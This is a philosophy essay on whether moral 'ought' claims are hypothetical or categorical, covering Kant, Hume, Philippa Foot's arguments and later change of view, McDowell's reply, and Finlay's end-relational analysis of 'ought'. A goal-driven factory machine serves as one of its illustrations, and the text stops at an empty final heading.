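# Hypothetical imperatives, moral language, and agents who do not share human values

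## The two questions and the ideas they depend on

A hypothetical imperative is a claim about what someone ought to do that depends on an end they have, such as "if you want the job, you ought to apply by Friday." An end is anything an agent wants or aims at, for its own sake or as a project, and it can be the good of other people as well as the agent's own comfort. A categorical imperative holds whatever the person's ends are. Philosophers have mostly treated moral claims as categorical. The British philosopher Philippa Foot argued against this view in *Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives* (1972), where she remarked that it had come to seem an unquestionable truth. The dispute involves two questions that people often treat as one, and a single example is enough to distinguish them.

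Someone tells three hearers, "You ought not to steal," though each could steal and get away with it. The first hearer cares how other people fare. If he asked why he ought not to steal, he might be told that people live worse when they must constantly guard their possessions. Foot gives this explanation in *In Defence of the Hypothetical Imperative* (1971), from which the example is adapted. The second hearer understands the explanation and fully agrees with it, but does not care. The third is a machine whose makers gave it one goal, to keep a factory running at full output, and there is unguarded steel in the yard next door.

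The first question, about language, is what the sentence means and whether it means the same thing in all three cases. The second, about the hearers, is whether any argument for the sentence could move each of them to leave the goods alone. Answering one does not settle the other. A doctor's statement that smoking causes lung cancer means the same to a patient who wants to live and to one who no longer does, though only the first has much use for it. So the machine's indifference does not by itself show that the moral sentence is false of it. The speaker could also persuade with a falsehood, by frightening off the indifferent man with an invented story about hidden cameras. But that would be an argument for not getting caught, and he would still be free to steal wherever he was sure there were no cameras.

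### Two kinds of imperative

The vocabulary comes from the German philosopher Immanuel Kant's *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). Kant defines an imperative as the formula of a command of reason, which always contains an "ought". He thinks only an imperfect will needs imperatives. Human beings do not always do what they recognise as good, so for them the principles of reason take the form of commands. A divine will would be subject to the same laws, but it would follow them by its own nature, so there would be no point in telling it that it ought to.

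Kant defines a hypothetical imperative as one that presents an action as necessary for getting something else that one wills or might will. A categorical imperative presents an action as necessary in itself, without reference to any further end.

Kant divides hypothetical imperatives into rules of skill and counsels of prudence. Rules of skill serve ends that a person may or may not have. For example, a person who wants to bisect a line must draw two arcs from its endpoints. The worth of such a rule does not depend on whether its end is good. A physician's instructions for curing a patient and a poisoner's for killing one are of equal worth as rules of skill, because each achieves its aim perfectly. Counsels of prudence serve happiness, an end that Kant thinks the speaker can safely assume because every human being has it by natural necessity. But nobody knows what happiness requires. Wealth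 may bring envy and worry, and a long life may be a long misery. Working out what would make a given person truly happy would take omniscience, so prudence yields only advice about what tends to help on average, such as diet, frugality and politeness.

Kant saw almost no need to explain why a hypothetical imperative binds a person. In his view, "whoever wills the end" also wills the indispensable means within his power, so far as reason governs what he does. Finding out which means work can take investigation. We learn from geometry, for example, that we can bisect a line by drawing two intersecting arcs from its ends. But for someone who knows this and fully wills to bisect the line, willing to draw the arcs is part of willing the end. In *How We Can Be Free*, the American philosopher Christine Korsgaard (2025) argues that Kant misunderstood the normativity of hypothetical imperatives, and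 that the contrast he drew with the moral case rests on this mistake.

Kant observes that a hypothetical imperative no longer binds us if we give up the aim it depends on. Somebody who no longer wants to bisect the line disobeys nothing by putting the compasses away. A moral law, as Kant understands it, applies whatever the hearer's aims, so the command not to lie holds for any rational being, human or not. If the factory machine counts as a rational being, then on this view the sentence about stealing holds for it too, whatever its makers built it to pursue.

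Grammar alone is not enough to tell which kind of imperative a sentence expresses. "You ought not to make a deceiving promise" might forbid the promise as evil in itself. It might also be disguised advice not to make one because you will lose your credit if the lie comes out. Kant worried that every imperative that seems categorical might secretly be hypothetical. He thought no example could settle the matter, because experience can never rule out that fear of disgrace, or some vaguer fear, secretly influenced someone who seemed to act from duty alone. He therefore set out to argue for a categorical imperative without appeal to experience.

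The conditional reading of moral language takes up the possibility that worried him. It holds that moral sentences state means-end claims, which are factual claims that an action promotes some end, or promotes it better than the alternatives do. The speaker leaves the end unsaid, assuming that the hearer shares it. The one large difference from what he had in mind is that the end need not be anybody's private advantage. In the case of stealing, it might be the security of everyone in the town.

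### What reason can do

Nearly half a century before the *Groundwork*, the Scottish philosopher David Hume argued in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, that reason alone can never move anyone to act. He held that reasoning either works out abstract relations, as in mathematics, or discovers causes and effects. Mathematics doesn't lead to action by itself. For example, a merchant totals his accounts with someone because he wants to know what sum will pay his debt. Causal reasoning is closer to action, but it still depends on attraction or aversion. A person who expects pleasure or pain from an object feels attraction or aversion to it, and the feeling spreads to whatever they learn through reasoning would bring the object about or prevent it. If they are indifferent to both a cause and its effect, learning that one produces the other doesn't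 move them.

An action therefore requires both a desire, which gives the impulse, and a belief about causes, which directs it. Philosophers now call this the Humean theory of motivation, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006) judges that it is probably still the dominant view. Its defenders often appeal to "direction of fit". A belief that does not match the world is at fault, but a desire can properly persist despite a mismatch because its role is to get the world changed. Opponents such as Thomas Nagel and John McDowell hold that a moral belief can move a person without any prior desire.

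Hume also concluded that reason cannot resist a desire, because resisting one takes an opposing impulse and reason cannot produce one. He also argued that a passion (his word for desires and emotions generally) cannot be false, because it does not represent anything. A man who is angry is no more representing something than when he is thirsty or more than five feet tall. A passion can be unreasonable only if it rests on a belief in something that does not exist or leads someone to choose means that will not work. Hence his notorious remark that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the world to a scratched finger. His next sentence shows that selfishness has no special standing in the theory, since he says it is also not contrary to reason for a man to choose his own total ruin to spare a stranger some slight uneasiness.

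Hume makes the same point with a chain of questions in *Concerning Moral Sentiment*, an appendix to his later *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals*. A man who is asked why he exercises says he wants to keep his health. Asked why he wants health, he says that sickness is painful, but he can give no reason for hating pain. The chain has to end at something a person wants for its own sake, and that desire does not come from reasoning.

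Hume was not a cynic about morality. He counted benevolence and kindness to children among the "calm" passions, which people mistake for reason because they cause so little disturbance. *Hume's Ethics* (2023) stresses that he was no moral sceptic and that he gave reason a major part in settling moral principles. In the *Enquiry*, he says that reason finds out which actions help or harm people, and a feeling for the happiness of mankind makes us prefer the helpful ones. He adds that someone totally indifferent to the end would be just as indifferent to the means, which is a fairly exact description of the second hearer.

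Hume argues in *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason* that reasoning can influence conduct in only two ways. It can inform someone that something they will want or fear exists, or it can show them how to get what they already want. A speaker can use both with a hearer who cares about others. With the indifferent man, the speaker has to find some other concern of his that the facts bear on. The machine will presumably respond to facts that bear on factory output, and those facts may not favour leaving the steel alone.

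Hume also set a standard of proof for anyone who wants more than this. He wrote that "'tis one thing to know virtue, and another to conform the will to it." To show that right and wrong bind every rational mind, one must show both that every such mind could discover moral truths and that discovering them necessarily influences the will of every well-disposed mind, however greatly minds differ. He thought nobody could prove the second claim in advance of experience, because only experience shows what causes what.

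### Four claims about one hearer

Suppose the speaker now concentrates on the indifferent man. Any of these might be at issue:

- It is true of him that he ought not to steal.
- He has a reason not to steal.
- He has some motivation not to steal.
- He is irrational if he steals anyway.

An "ought" can be true of someone without giving him a reason to act. A rule of etiquette applies even to a guest who thinks it silly, and he may be right that he has no reason to follow it. Many people believe that moral rules have what philosophers call authority, a feature that etiquette lacks and that would give every agent a reason to comply. Having a reason is also different from being motivated. A deeply depressed man may have an excellent reason to answer a letter but no motivation to do it. Someone can also be motivated to do something he has no reason to do. In one of Hume's examples, a man reaches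 for a fruit because, from a distance, he mistakes it for a delicious one.

The charge of irrationality is even stronger, since someone can fail to act on a reason he has never heard of without being irrational. Foot reserved the charge for people who in some way defeat their own purposes, and held that a man who sees no reason to obey moral rules can be convicted "of villainy but not of inconsistency". Moral rationalists disagree, holding that immorality is always a failure of reason.

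Much of the argument in this field is about which of these claims imply others. Björklund, Björnsson and colleagues (2011), in *Recent Work on Motivational Internalism*, warn against confusing two such links: that a moral obligation always brings a reason, and that a reason always requires a desire, perhaps one the agent would have only under ideal conditions. Each is attractive, but together they imply that someone who would have no relevant desire even under ideal conditions has no obligation. A thief who lacked such a desire would therefore have no duty to stop stealing. Anyone who finds that unacceptable has to reject at least one of the links.

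A third link is between moral judgment and motivation. Motivational internalism is the view that anyone who sincerely judges that she morally ought to do something is necessarily at least somewhat moved to do it. Externalists deny that this is necessary. They can grant that moral judgments nearly always move people, and can attribute this to deep features of human nature, but they think there could be an amoralist, someone who understands moral judgments and accepts them as true but is not moved by them. Internalists usually reply that the supposed amoralist has not really made the judgment and is using "wrong" as if in quotation marks. An unrepentant criminal who wants a shorter sentence uses the word this way when he tells the court that what he did was wrong.

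The main argument for internalism starts from how reliably people's motivation changes when they change their minds about what is right. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jones joins protests outside an abortion clinic until Thomson persuades her that abortion is permissible. Everyone would then expect Jones to stop protesting. Internalism explains this directly. The philosopher Michael Smith argued that externalists can explain it only by attributing to good people a general desire to do whatever is right. He thought such a desire a kind of fetish, since good people care about justice and about their friends for their own sake. Sigrún Svavarsdóttir replied, in defense of externalism, that a concern to be moral includes a concern to be honest, fair and kind, and leaves room for direct concern for other people. Her reply seems to answer the charge of fetishism, though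 externalists still have to explain the psychology in more detail.

Simple internalism has its own difficulty with people who are depressed or exhausted, and who seem to keep their moral opinions while losing all motivation. Many internalists have retreated to a conditional version, on which a moral judgment motivates anyone who is psychologically normal or practically rational. Björklund and colleagues point out two problems with this version. The condition must be specified without making the thesis empty, and if people can make a moral judgment without being motivated, moral judgments might be ordinary beliefs that motivate nobody by themselves. Philosophers are almost evenly split on internalism. David Bourget and Chalmers, in *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, put the question to English-speaking philosophers around the world, and PhilPapers' *Moral motivation* results show that 41 per cent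 of 1,429 respondents accept or lean towards internalism and 39 per cent externalism.

If internalism is right, the hard part of persuading the indifferent man to stop stealing is getting him to accept the sentence, since accepting it would already give him a little motivation to stop. If externalism is right, he may accept it at once and go on stealing, so something other than accepting it has to stop him.

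### Four positions

Four positions on moral language answer both questions, and all four hold that moral judgments can be true or false. This leaves out non-cognitivism, the view that moral judgments express desires or similar attitudes rather than beliefs. In PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 21 per cent of respondents accepted or leaned towards non-cognitivism, and 69 per cent accepted or leaned towards cognitivism.

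| Position | What does "You ought not to steal" mean? | Could an argument for it move a hearer with other ends? |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional reading | Not stealing promotes ends that the speaker takes the hearer to share. This is a factual claim and may well be true. | Only by connecting the action to some end the hearer does have. |
| Error theory | Stealing breaks a rule with authority over every agent. Nothing has such authority, so the claim is untrue. | No sound argument could show that the rule has this authority. Appeals to the hearer's own ends may still work. |
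| Kantian rationalism | Reason forbids stealing to every rational being, whatever its ends. | Yes, in principle, if the hearer is rational. Inclination may still win. |
| Moral realism | Stealing is wrong as a matter of fact, and the fact does not depend on the hearer's ends. | Argument may establish the fact. Realists disagree about whether knowing it must move anyone. |

On the last entry, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that moral realists don't have to hold that moral facts would move everyone who grasped them, whatever their psychology. *O debate sobre motivação no realismo moral naturalista* (Ferreira, 2025) argues that externalism supports one naturalistic form of realism.

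The conditional reading and error theory agree almost entirely about persuasion but give opposite accounts of meaning. Showing that nothing could persuade the machine not to take the steel would therefore not help anyone choose between them. Evidence about how people use moral words might help, especially how they apply them to someone whose ends they know differ from their own.

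## Foot's case for a morality of hypothetical imperatives

Foot's argument starts from how we use the word "should". Suppose we tell a traveller he should take a certain train because we think he is going home. We have to take this back if he tells us he is going somewhere else, if the train does not go to his town, or if there is a better one. Foot calls this a hypothetical use of "should" because it depends on what the hearer wants or what is in his interest.

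A moral "should" does not need support from the agent's desires or interests. If a man says he doesn't care about other people's property and stands to gain by stealing, we do not take back the claim that he shouldn't steal. We support the claim by pointing to the nature of the action. We might show, in an example from Foot's 1971 paper, that an action deprives innocent people of life or liberty, with no special circumstances to justify it.

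Despite what her title might suggest, Foot concedes at the outset that the moral "should", as people now use it, applies to all three hearers of the sentence about stealing, including the two who don't care. This is awkward for the conditional reading, because its defenders have to explain why speakers don't withdraw the word when the shared end turns out to be missing. But Foot claims that the usage proves much less than Kant's followers think.

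### Etiquette and club rules

Etiquette requires people to answer a third-person invitation in the third person. The rule applies even to someone with good reasons to ignore what Foot calls "this piece of nonsense". Similarly, a club secretary tells a member that he should not bring ladies into the smoking room. The member answers that he is resigning tomorrow and does not care what the club thinks of him. The secretary does not then say he was mistaken, because the club's rule is enough to justify his use of "should".

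The "should" in a rule of etiquette applies even to someone who does not care about etiquette, but no Kantian thinks this makes the rule a categorical imperative. Kantians must therefore mean something more by the term. Foot thinks they mean that morality has an authority etiquette lacks, and she says that people repeat this claim more often than they explain it.

In 1971 Foot put a dilemma to anyone who holds that the moral "should" always supplies a reason. If every "should" of this kind supplies one, people can create reasons by making up silly rules and stating them with a "should". A club could give its members a reason to hop over the threshold on Tuesdays simply by ruling that they should. But if a "should" can be correct without supplying a reason, the Kantian has to explain why the moral one is different. Saying that moral considerations "just do" give reasons does not help, since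 a devotee of etiquette could say the same about his rules.

The dilemma puts the burden of proof on the Kantian, but it doesn't show that no one could meet it. Foot granted that if Kant had derived morality from reason, everyone would have reason to act morally, whatever their desires. She concluded that people who reject Kant's derivation, as most of her colleagues did, have no good argument left against hypothetical imperatives in morals.

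She also considered two arguments that the amoral man is irrational. The first is that he disregards a rule he has accepted. But he has only agreed that some conduct is immoral, and a person can agree that something is bad manners without adopting a rule against it. The second is that he is inconsistent in wanting people not to do to him what he proposes to do to them. But a burglar who locks his own front door wants exactly this, and he can get everything he wants. Foot concluded that the amoral man can be called a villain but is not necessarily irrational, because immorality need not defeat his purposes or work to his disadvantage.

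### The feeling of having to

Kantians often say that moral requirements are inescapable, or that we simply have to obey them. In the 1972 paper, Foot goes through the ordinary senses of "have to" to see whether any fits. A man has to go along if strong men are pulling him, but morality does not compel anyone physically. A woman with a bad cold has to stay in bed or suffer for it, but moral necessity is not supposed to depend on a penalty. A nurse has to make her rounds at a certain time, but only while she accepts the job.

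Foot suggests that there may be no further sense to find. People taught morality strictly feel that they cannot escape its demands, and may mistake this feeling for a thought about a special kind of necessity. She compares the feeling to the sensation of falling, which a person can have without believing that they are moving downward. Nobody looks for a special sense of "falling" to describe that sensation.

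Foot had a similar doubt about the sentence "One ought to be moral". If "ought" means "morally ought", the sentence is a tautology. If the sentence means that being moral is prudent or good manners, it makes sense but is not what a Kantian wants to say. Foot had never met anyone who could explain an "ought" that belonged to no system.

The Kant scholar Lewis White Beck replied in *Mrs. Foot on the Sufficiency of Hypothetical Imperatives* (1971) that Foot had picked the wrong comparison and that morality should be compared with logic. "One ought to avoid the fallacy of denying the antecedent" rules out reasoning that, because rain wets the grass and it has not rained, the grass must be dry. We don't justify this rule by reminding someone that he wants a good reputation as a logician. Being logical consists in avoiding such fallacies, so nobody can describe the goal without mentioning the rules.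 Beck thinks moral rules are related in the same way to the goal of being worthy of happiness. A person can move to a country where our bad manners are good manners, he says, but the most general moral principles, like those of logic, still apply to him there. And since nobody can argue for being logical without assuming logic, Beck doesn't think it counts against morality that nobody can prove we ought to be moral.

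Beck's comparison shows that a rule can be legitimate without an external proof, but it is less clear that morality is a rule of this sort. A burglar needs logic whatever his aims, because if he reasons badly he will pick an occupied house or an empty safe. His indifference to the householder does not spoil his plans in the same way, and this difference is enough for Foot's argument.

In *Categorical Moral Requirements*, Bakhurst (2022) reports another objection, from the philosopher D. Z. Phillips. A person can resign from a club whose rules they find burdensome, or give up chess if they dislike it, but nobody can resign from morality. Foot had anticipated much of this in 1971. She agreed that a man can avoid being a bad husband by never marrying, and that he cannot avoid being unjust by not caring about justice. But he can't avoid being rude by not caring about manners either. Phillips's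 point therefore weakens the example of the smoking room but has little effect on the example of the invitation.

### A should for people who share an aim

Foot's two papers are easier to understand with a distinction she drew in 1971 between two senses of "hypothetical imperative". The first concerns how speakers use the word "should". In this sense, the advice to the traveller is hypothetical and moral judgments are not. The second concerns how a person reasons about what to do. In this sense, someone treats a "should" as a hypothetical imperative if he concludes "So I'll do it" only when the action serves something he wants or is in his interest.

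Most people accept that etiquette's rule about invitations applies to them, and then ask whether they have any reason to follow it. Foot thinks a person can treat morality the same way without making a mistake in reasoning. Her claim that morality is a system of hypothetical imperatives is therefore about reasoning, and it is compatible with everything she concedes about how people use moral language.

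She then suggested that the usage could change too, without "destroying or even disrupting morality". Her model is how people already talk in a group with a common aim, such as preventing a war or robbing a bank. Members tell each other that certain things should be done, and since they all know the aim, they needn't add "because we want to stop the war". They don't use "should" this way about outsiders. If a shopkeeper's business is in their way, they don't say that he should move, though they may say that they should try to get him to. Moral speakers could talk like this among themselves. The conditional reading holds that moral language already works in roughly the way Foot proposed as a reform.

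According to Foot, we would lose only the ability to say that people outside the moral group shouldn't act as they do, which is one of our many ways of expressing hostility towards them. We could still call the indifferent thief dishonest and lock him up.

The loss seems larger than that. We often tell people what they should do before we know what they care about, and under the new usage a thief could refute us by truthfully saying he does not care. Beck objected to any ethical system that does not let us condemn a set of hypothetical imperatives for serving unworthy ends. Foot could answer that we can still condemn the bank robbers as unjust. But calling them unjust would no longer imply that they should stop, which is part of what many people mean when they call a robbery unjust.

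### Desires that are not selfish

Kant thought that a person who acted only on hypothetical imperatives could not be moral, because he believed that people who are not acting from duty always seek their own pleasure or happiness. In his early lectures he said that the rule about lying in such a system would be not to lie if lying harms you. Foot accepts that the objection would succeed if this psychology were true, since nobody who reasoned this way would submit to torture rather than betray his friends. But she sees no reason to believe Kant's psychology. A man may want, more than anything in the world, to help other people, and his hypothetical imperatives will then be about how to help them.

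Someone who helps others simply because he wants their good does not do good by accident, since he already has the end that defines charity. He differs from a trader who is honest because it pays, and who will cheat when cheating pays better. Foot remarks that honest actions may happen to further a man's career, but "charitable actions do not happen to further the good of others."

A morality of hypothetical imperatives also has room for effort and self-discipline. A man who wants to be a respectable philosopher should get up in the morning and work, even if the thought of being one does not move him at that moment. Foot counts his long-term aims and the causes he is devoted to among the things he wants, and these often conflict with what he feels like doing.

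Foot found justice and honesty harder to explain than charity, because neither has a single end, as charity does in the good of others. Stealing from the rich to give to the poor might do good on the whole and still be unjust. Foot's just man therefore loves truth and liberty, and wants every person to have a certain minimum of respect. He is honest even on the rare occasions when honesty benefits nobody, because he wants to live openly and in good faith with his neighbours. Such people certainly exist, but her account makes justice depend on a rather specific set of attachments, and a kind person could lack some of them.

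Kant's followers will still ask what happens if the good man stops caring, and they would say that he has a duty to care. Foot replied that a moral man does care about suffering and injustice, but not "because he ought", and that telling an amoral man he ought to care gives him no reason to start. She thought that people cling to the categorical imperative partly out of fear that they or others might change. She answered this fear with the example of the people of Leningrad, who held out through the German siege in the Second World War. So far as she knew, it did not trouble them that their defence depended on a loyalty their fellow citizens might not have had. She thought we might have less to fear if we saw ourselves as "volunteers banded together to fight for liberty and justice".

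Leningrad is an imperfect example for Foot because the city's defence did not rest on devotion alone. The Soviet state also conscripted soldiers and shot deserters. Still, the siege suggests that people can be extremely attached to something without believing that reason requires it. It does not show what to do about someone who never had the attachment, and Foot did not claim that it did. In her view, all we can do about other people who lack moral concerns is note what they are like and try to stop them from doing harm.

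### McDowell's reply

John McDowell replied to Foot in *Are Moral Requirements Hypothetical Imperatives?* (1978). He attacked the assumption, which she shared with Hume, that moral reasons depend on a prior desire, and held that a person's view of the situation can be enough to give them a reason to act. In one of Bakhurst's examples, a woman sees that her words have embarrassed someone and takes this as a reason to apologise. She then wants to apologise because she has seen the reason, so the desire doesn't need to be there first.

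On this account, moral education consists in learning "to see situations in a special light, as constituting reasons for acting". An indifferent person therefore misses something about the situation that a virtuous person sees, so the two differ in more than their feelings.

McDowell also held that in serious cases moral reasons "silence" competing considerations rather than outweigh them, so that those considerations no longer count as reasons at all. If a defendant is innocent, the convenience of convicting him is no reason to do it. Silencing does not always occur. Bakhurst says that when a lie is trivial, the reasons for telling it can defeat the moral reasons against it. Silencing is also compatible with temptation, since a virtuous person can vividly understand the attraction of something she sees no reason to do.

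In another of Bakhurst's examples, an employer, Harry, is about to dismiss a man called Anthony. A colleague urges Harry to consider the harm this would do, and she may need to remind him that Anthony has dependents or will struggle to find another job. If Harry changes his mind, McDowell can say that Harry has come to see a reason and now wants to act on it. A follower of Hume can say that Harry already had some concern for other people and that the details engaged it. Both accounts fit, so we cannot use cases of successful persuasion to decide between them.

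The more revealing case is the man who accepts the speaker's explanation of the harm stealing does but remains indifferent to stealing. McDowell can say that this man has a reason he does not see. But Foot's devotee of etiquette might also claim to see that an invitation in the third person calls for a reply in the third person, and that the rest of us are blind to this. McDowell needs to explain why the man who is indifferent to stealing is missing something and we are not. Bakhurst considers a related complaint, that these reasons are incomplete until something more general explains why they are reasons. He concludes that ordinary moral reasons are sufficient without a supreme principle behind them, though Aristotelian and Kantian ideas can help illuminate them.

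That may well be how moral reasons look to someone who already responds to them, and Foot's first two papers contain no good argument against it. McDowell has shown that a virtuous person's reasons need not begin with a desire. But his account gives the speaker no new argument that would move the indifferent man, so he and Foot disagree less about persuasion than they first appear to.

### Why Foot gave the position up

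Foot changed her view twice on whether everyone has reason to be just. In *Moral Beliefs*, a paper of the late 1950s, she argued that everyone does, because people need the virtues much as they need sound limbs, whatever they want. This argument had difficulty with the "tight corner", where acting justly does a person serious harm. By 1972 she had stopped claiming that justice always benefits the just person, and with it that everyone has reason to be just. In *Natural Goodness* (2001) she again claimed that everyone has reason to be just, but on new grounds.

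The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philippa Foot* (2018) points out that critics often misrepresent Foot's middle view. She continued to think that facts about human life fix the content of moral rules, so she never held that the rules are mere conventions. She also did not think that all reasons depend on desire, since she held that considerations of self-interest give a person reasons whether or not he cares about them. Hacker-Wright (2026), in *Notes to Philippa Foot*, observes that Michael Smith argued against her on this point even though she agreed with him.

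This exception for self-interest proved to be the theory's weak point. *The Grammar of Goodness* (Voorhoeve, 2009) records a 2002 conversation in which Foot describes a young smoker who does not care about getting lung cancer in twenty years. Most of us want to say that he is being silly and that he has a reason to stop, whatever he feels now. If he does, then some reasons do not depend on what a person cares about, and Foot could not see how to count prudence among them while excluding justice and charity. The argument is effective against her own earlier view, but it has less force against a thorough follower of Hume, who can accept that the smoker makes no mistake in reasoning if he really doesn't care.

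Foot told Voorhoeve that she had been "brash" in 1972 to say that reasons depended on desires. She credited her friend Warren Quinn with changing her mind. Philosophers usually begin with a theory of rational action and then try to show that moral action meets its standard. Quinn asked why practical rationality would matter so much if it could permit, or even require, disgraceful actions. If we treat practical rationality as a kind of master virtue, a theory of it that recommends something shameful must be a bad one.

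Foot (2004), in *Rationality and Goodness*, tests this on a real case. In February 1944 a farm boy from the Sudetenland wrote to his parents that he and a friend were to die for refusing to join the SS. Joining would have saved his life, so self-interest cannot explain why his choice was rational. He wrote that they would rather die, but Foot doubts that this preference explains it either. If preferring an option were enough to make choosing it rational, every choice would be rational, and it is unrealistic to suppose that he had lost his desire to live.

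On Foot's 1972 view, the boy did have a reason to refuse, because he plainly cared about not taking part in atrocities. But on that view, another boy without this concern would not have had the same reason. Foot now wanted to say that anyone in his position had it. She also withdrew the comparison with etiquette, writing that some uses of "should" refer only to existing rules but that the moral "should" is obviously not one of them. She does not argue for this in that passage, although her first two papers had made it far from obvious.

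Quinn's argument also depends on treating practical rationality as something admirable. A defender of the 1972 view can instead treat it like cleverness, which is useful to good and bad people alike. Voorhoeve pressed Foot on a related point, suggesting that a person who bungles the means to his own ends has a different kind of fault from one who has the wrong ends. She answered that human life needs both skill with means and the recognition of moral reasons, so lacking either is a defect in practical rationality. She did not return to the claim that moral reasons always outweigh others. A soldier in enemy hands may lie to save himself, and an unexpected chance to fulfil a long-cherished desire can outweigh a trivial promise.

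Foot sets out the theory behind this answer in *Natural Goodness*, where she argues that we judge living things by what their kind of life requires. She told Baggini in *The Natural* that a hedgehog that ran from a predator would be defective, because hedgehogs defend themselves by curling up. Human children are born helpless, so humans need to look after them, and a parent who sees no reason to do so has a defect of the same general sort. Human needs include more than survival and reproduction, since Foot did not think that choosing to remain childless was a defect.

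On this view, the indifferent man is a defective human being who has a reason not to steal but fails to recognise it. Being told this may not trouble him, just as the young smoker is not troubled by hearing about his lungs. The theory does not cover the factory machine. Foot told Baggini that this sense of "good" applies only to living things, unlike the "good" in "good vacuum cleaner", which depends on the interests of the people who use the machine.

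## Reading moral terms as claims about means to shared ends

Foot suggested that people could come to leave a shared aim unstated when they make moral claims. In *Oughts and Ends* (2021, first published in 2009), Stephen Finlay argues that we already talk this way. He intends his theory to explain what ordinary speakers mean by every legitimate use of "ought", including moral uses. If he is right, "You ought not to steal" is a claim about what would promote some end, even when the hearer doesn't care about that end.

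Finlay calls this the end-relational theory. In his book *Confusion of Tongues* (2014), he extends it from "ought" to "good" and "reason", and tries to define all three words without using any other normative word, such as "better" or "duty". Many philosophers think this is impossible, because definitions of "ought" tend to use another normative word, as in "what there is most reason to do". Finlay begins with the uses that puzzle people least, such as advice to a fugitive, and then tests how far the same account applies to other uses.

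### "Must", "may" and "ought"

The sentence "In order to evade arrest, Max ought to mingle with the crowd" can be true even if Max morally ought to give himself up. It is also consistent with "In order to be arrested, Max ought not to mingle with the crowd." Finlay concludes that the "in order to" phrase specifies the end that the "ought" concerns. He can therefore also deny that Max's wanting to escape is enough to make it true, without qualification, that Max ought to mingle.

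"Must" and "may" can be used without giving advice. For example, someone might predict that, with voters this unhappy, there must be a change of government at the next election. Philosophers explain such words using possible worlds, which are ways things could go. On this explanation, "it must be that p" means that p is true in every possible world that fits certain circumstances, and "it may be that p" means that p is true in at least one such world. The circumstances can include the laws of physics, the facts of the situation, or what somebody knows.

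Finlay adds an end to the circumstances. "In order to earn money, you must have a job" roughly means that, as things stand, you have a job in every possible world where you earn money. He says this "must" both states a fact about what is possible and guides the hearer's choice.

"Ought" looks harder, but it too has a use that is not advice, as in "It ought to rain tomorrow". "Kitty ought to be arriving soon" could be either a forecast or a remark about what she is supposed to do. Finlay treats the forecast as the basic use. It means that rain is more likely than any relevant alternative. Write C for the circumstances, e for the end, p for an action and r for any alternative to it, and let Pr(p | C, e) be the probability of p given C and e. Finlay's definitions then come to this:

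- In order that e, it must be that p: p is true in every possible world where C and e hold. In symbols, for all w, if C and e hold at w, then p holds at w.
- In order that e, it may be that p: p is true in at least one such world. In symbols, for some w, C, e and p all hold at w.
- In order that e, it ought to be that p: given C and e, p is more likely than any alternative. In symbols, Pr(p | C, e) > Pr(r | C, e) for every r.

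An action that occurs in every world where the end comes about is certain, and therefore also the likeliest, so "must" implies "ought". The likeliest action has to occur in at least one of those worlds, so "ought" implies "may". Both implications also hold in ordinary speech.

In a later paper, *‘Ought’*, Finlay illustrates this with Theseus, who is running through the Labyrinth to kill the minotaur before it kills his companions. He comes to three doors. Door A gives him a 50 per cent chance of success, door B gives him 30 per cent and door C gives him none. We would say that he ought to take A but doesn't have to, since he could take B. We would also say that he must take either A or B, and must not take C. These verdicts all follow from the definitions, provided that Theseus was equally likely to try each door.

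### What Max ought to do

That proviso is needed because the definition of "ought" seems to reverse the relevant conditional probability. When we advise Max, we want to know how likely he is to escape if he mingles, but Finlay's definition concerns how likely it is that he mingled, given that he escapes.

Suppose mingling with the crowd succeeds 60 per cent of the time and slipping out of the back door succeeds 80 per cent of the time. Max obviously ought to use the back door. Imagine 100 cases in which he is equally likely to do either. He mingles in 50 of them and escapes 30 times, and he uses the back door in the other 50 and escapes 40 times. The back door accounts for 40 of the 70 escapes, or 57 per cent, so the definition gives the right answer.

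But suppose Max loves crowds and is 90 per cent likely to mingle whatever anyone tells him. Out of 100 cases, he mingles in 90 and escapes in 54 of those. He uses the back door in the other 10 and escapes in 8. Mingling accounts for 54 of the 62 escapes, or 87 per cent, so the definition implies that he ought to mingle, though the back door is still the better way out. What Max ought to do can't depend on how likely he is to do it anyway.

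Finlay's solution is to leave the agent's habits and inclinations out of the circumstances. Before adding the end, we treat Max as equally likely to choose any of his options, an assumption that Finlay calls symmetry of choice. The reason it works is clear from a standard rule of probability (with C left out for brevity):

Pr(p | e) / Pr(r | e) = [Pr(e | p) / Pr(e | r)] × [Pr(p) / Pr(r)]

The last fraction compares how likely the two acts were beforehand. If they were equally likely, it equals 1, and the act that makes escape more likely is always the more likely act given escape. Without that assumption, Max's taste for crowds makes mingling nine times as likely beforehand, which outweighs the back door's higher chance of escape.

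Finlay has some independent support for this assumption, though it may look ad hoc. If Max will never mingle because he wrongly thinks it hopeless, we still say that he *could* escape by mingling, so we ignore his inclinations there too. Finlay also compares the assumption to Kant's view that a person deciding what to do has to regard every option as open. The philosopher Fabrizio Cariani objected that new information might upset the balance, for example if snow made Max less inclined to go outside. Finlay replied that we apply the assumption last, after adding all the other facts about the situation, because Max has to choose in that situation.

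In *The End-Relational Theory of ‘Ought’ and the Weight of Reasons*, Evers (2010) found a case that the assumption does not cover. Some acts are unlikely because they are hard to carry out, whatever the agent's inclinations. Suppose anyone who gets over a high wall is sure to escape, but only one in twenty people who try get over it. If 100 people try each route, 60 escape through the crowd, 80 by the back door and 5 over the wall. Getting over the wall is the most effective act, but it is the least likely given that someone escaped.

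Finlay responded to Evers by treating each act as equally likely to be performed, not merely attempted. On that approach, if the end is to be very rich, "You ought to win the lottery" is true only if we pretend that the odds are far better than they are. It would be simpler to count as options only what Max can set about doing. Trying to climb the wall then ranks last, as it should, because it succeeds one time in twenty. Finlay's later paper takes a similar approach, limiting the alternatives to options within the agent's power.

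Finlay needs some freedom to choose which alternatives count anyway. The surest way for Max to evade arrest might be to shoot himself, but nobody would say that he ought to do that in order to evade arrest. Finlay suggests that the speaker really means evading arrest *unharmed*, or that nobody in the conversation counts suicide as an option. Both suggestions are plausible, but they require us to take account of much of what we know about Max's other ends before the calculation starts.

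Finlay defines "ought" by the chance of the act given the end, rather than the chance of the end given the act. Evers points out that this order explains how "ought" is related to "must" and "may", and also fits the use of "ought" in forecasts. But he finds it odd that advice to Max should be about what Max probably did if he got away. Two claims can agree in every case and still differ in meaning, so the correct verdicts don't quite establish that Finlay has found what speakers mean.

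### Saying it to someone who does not share the end

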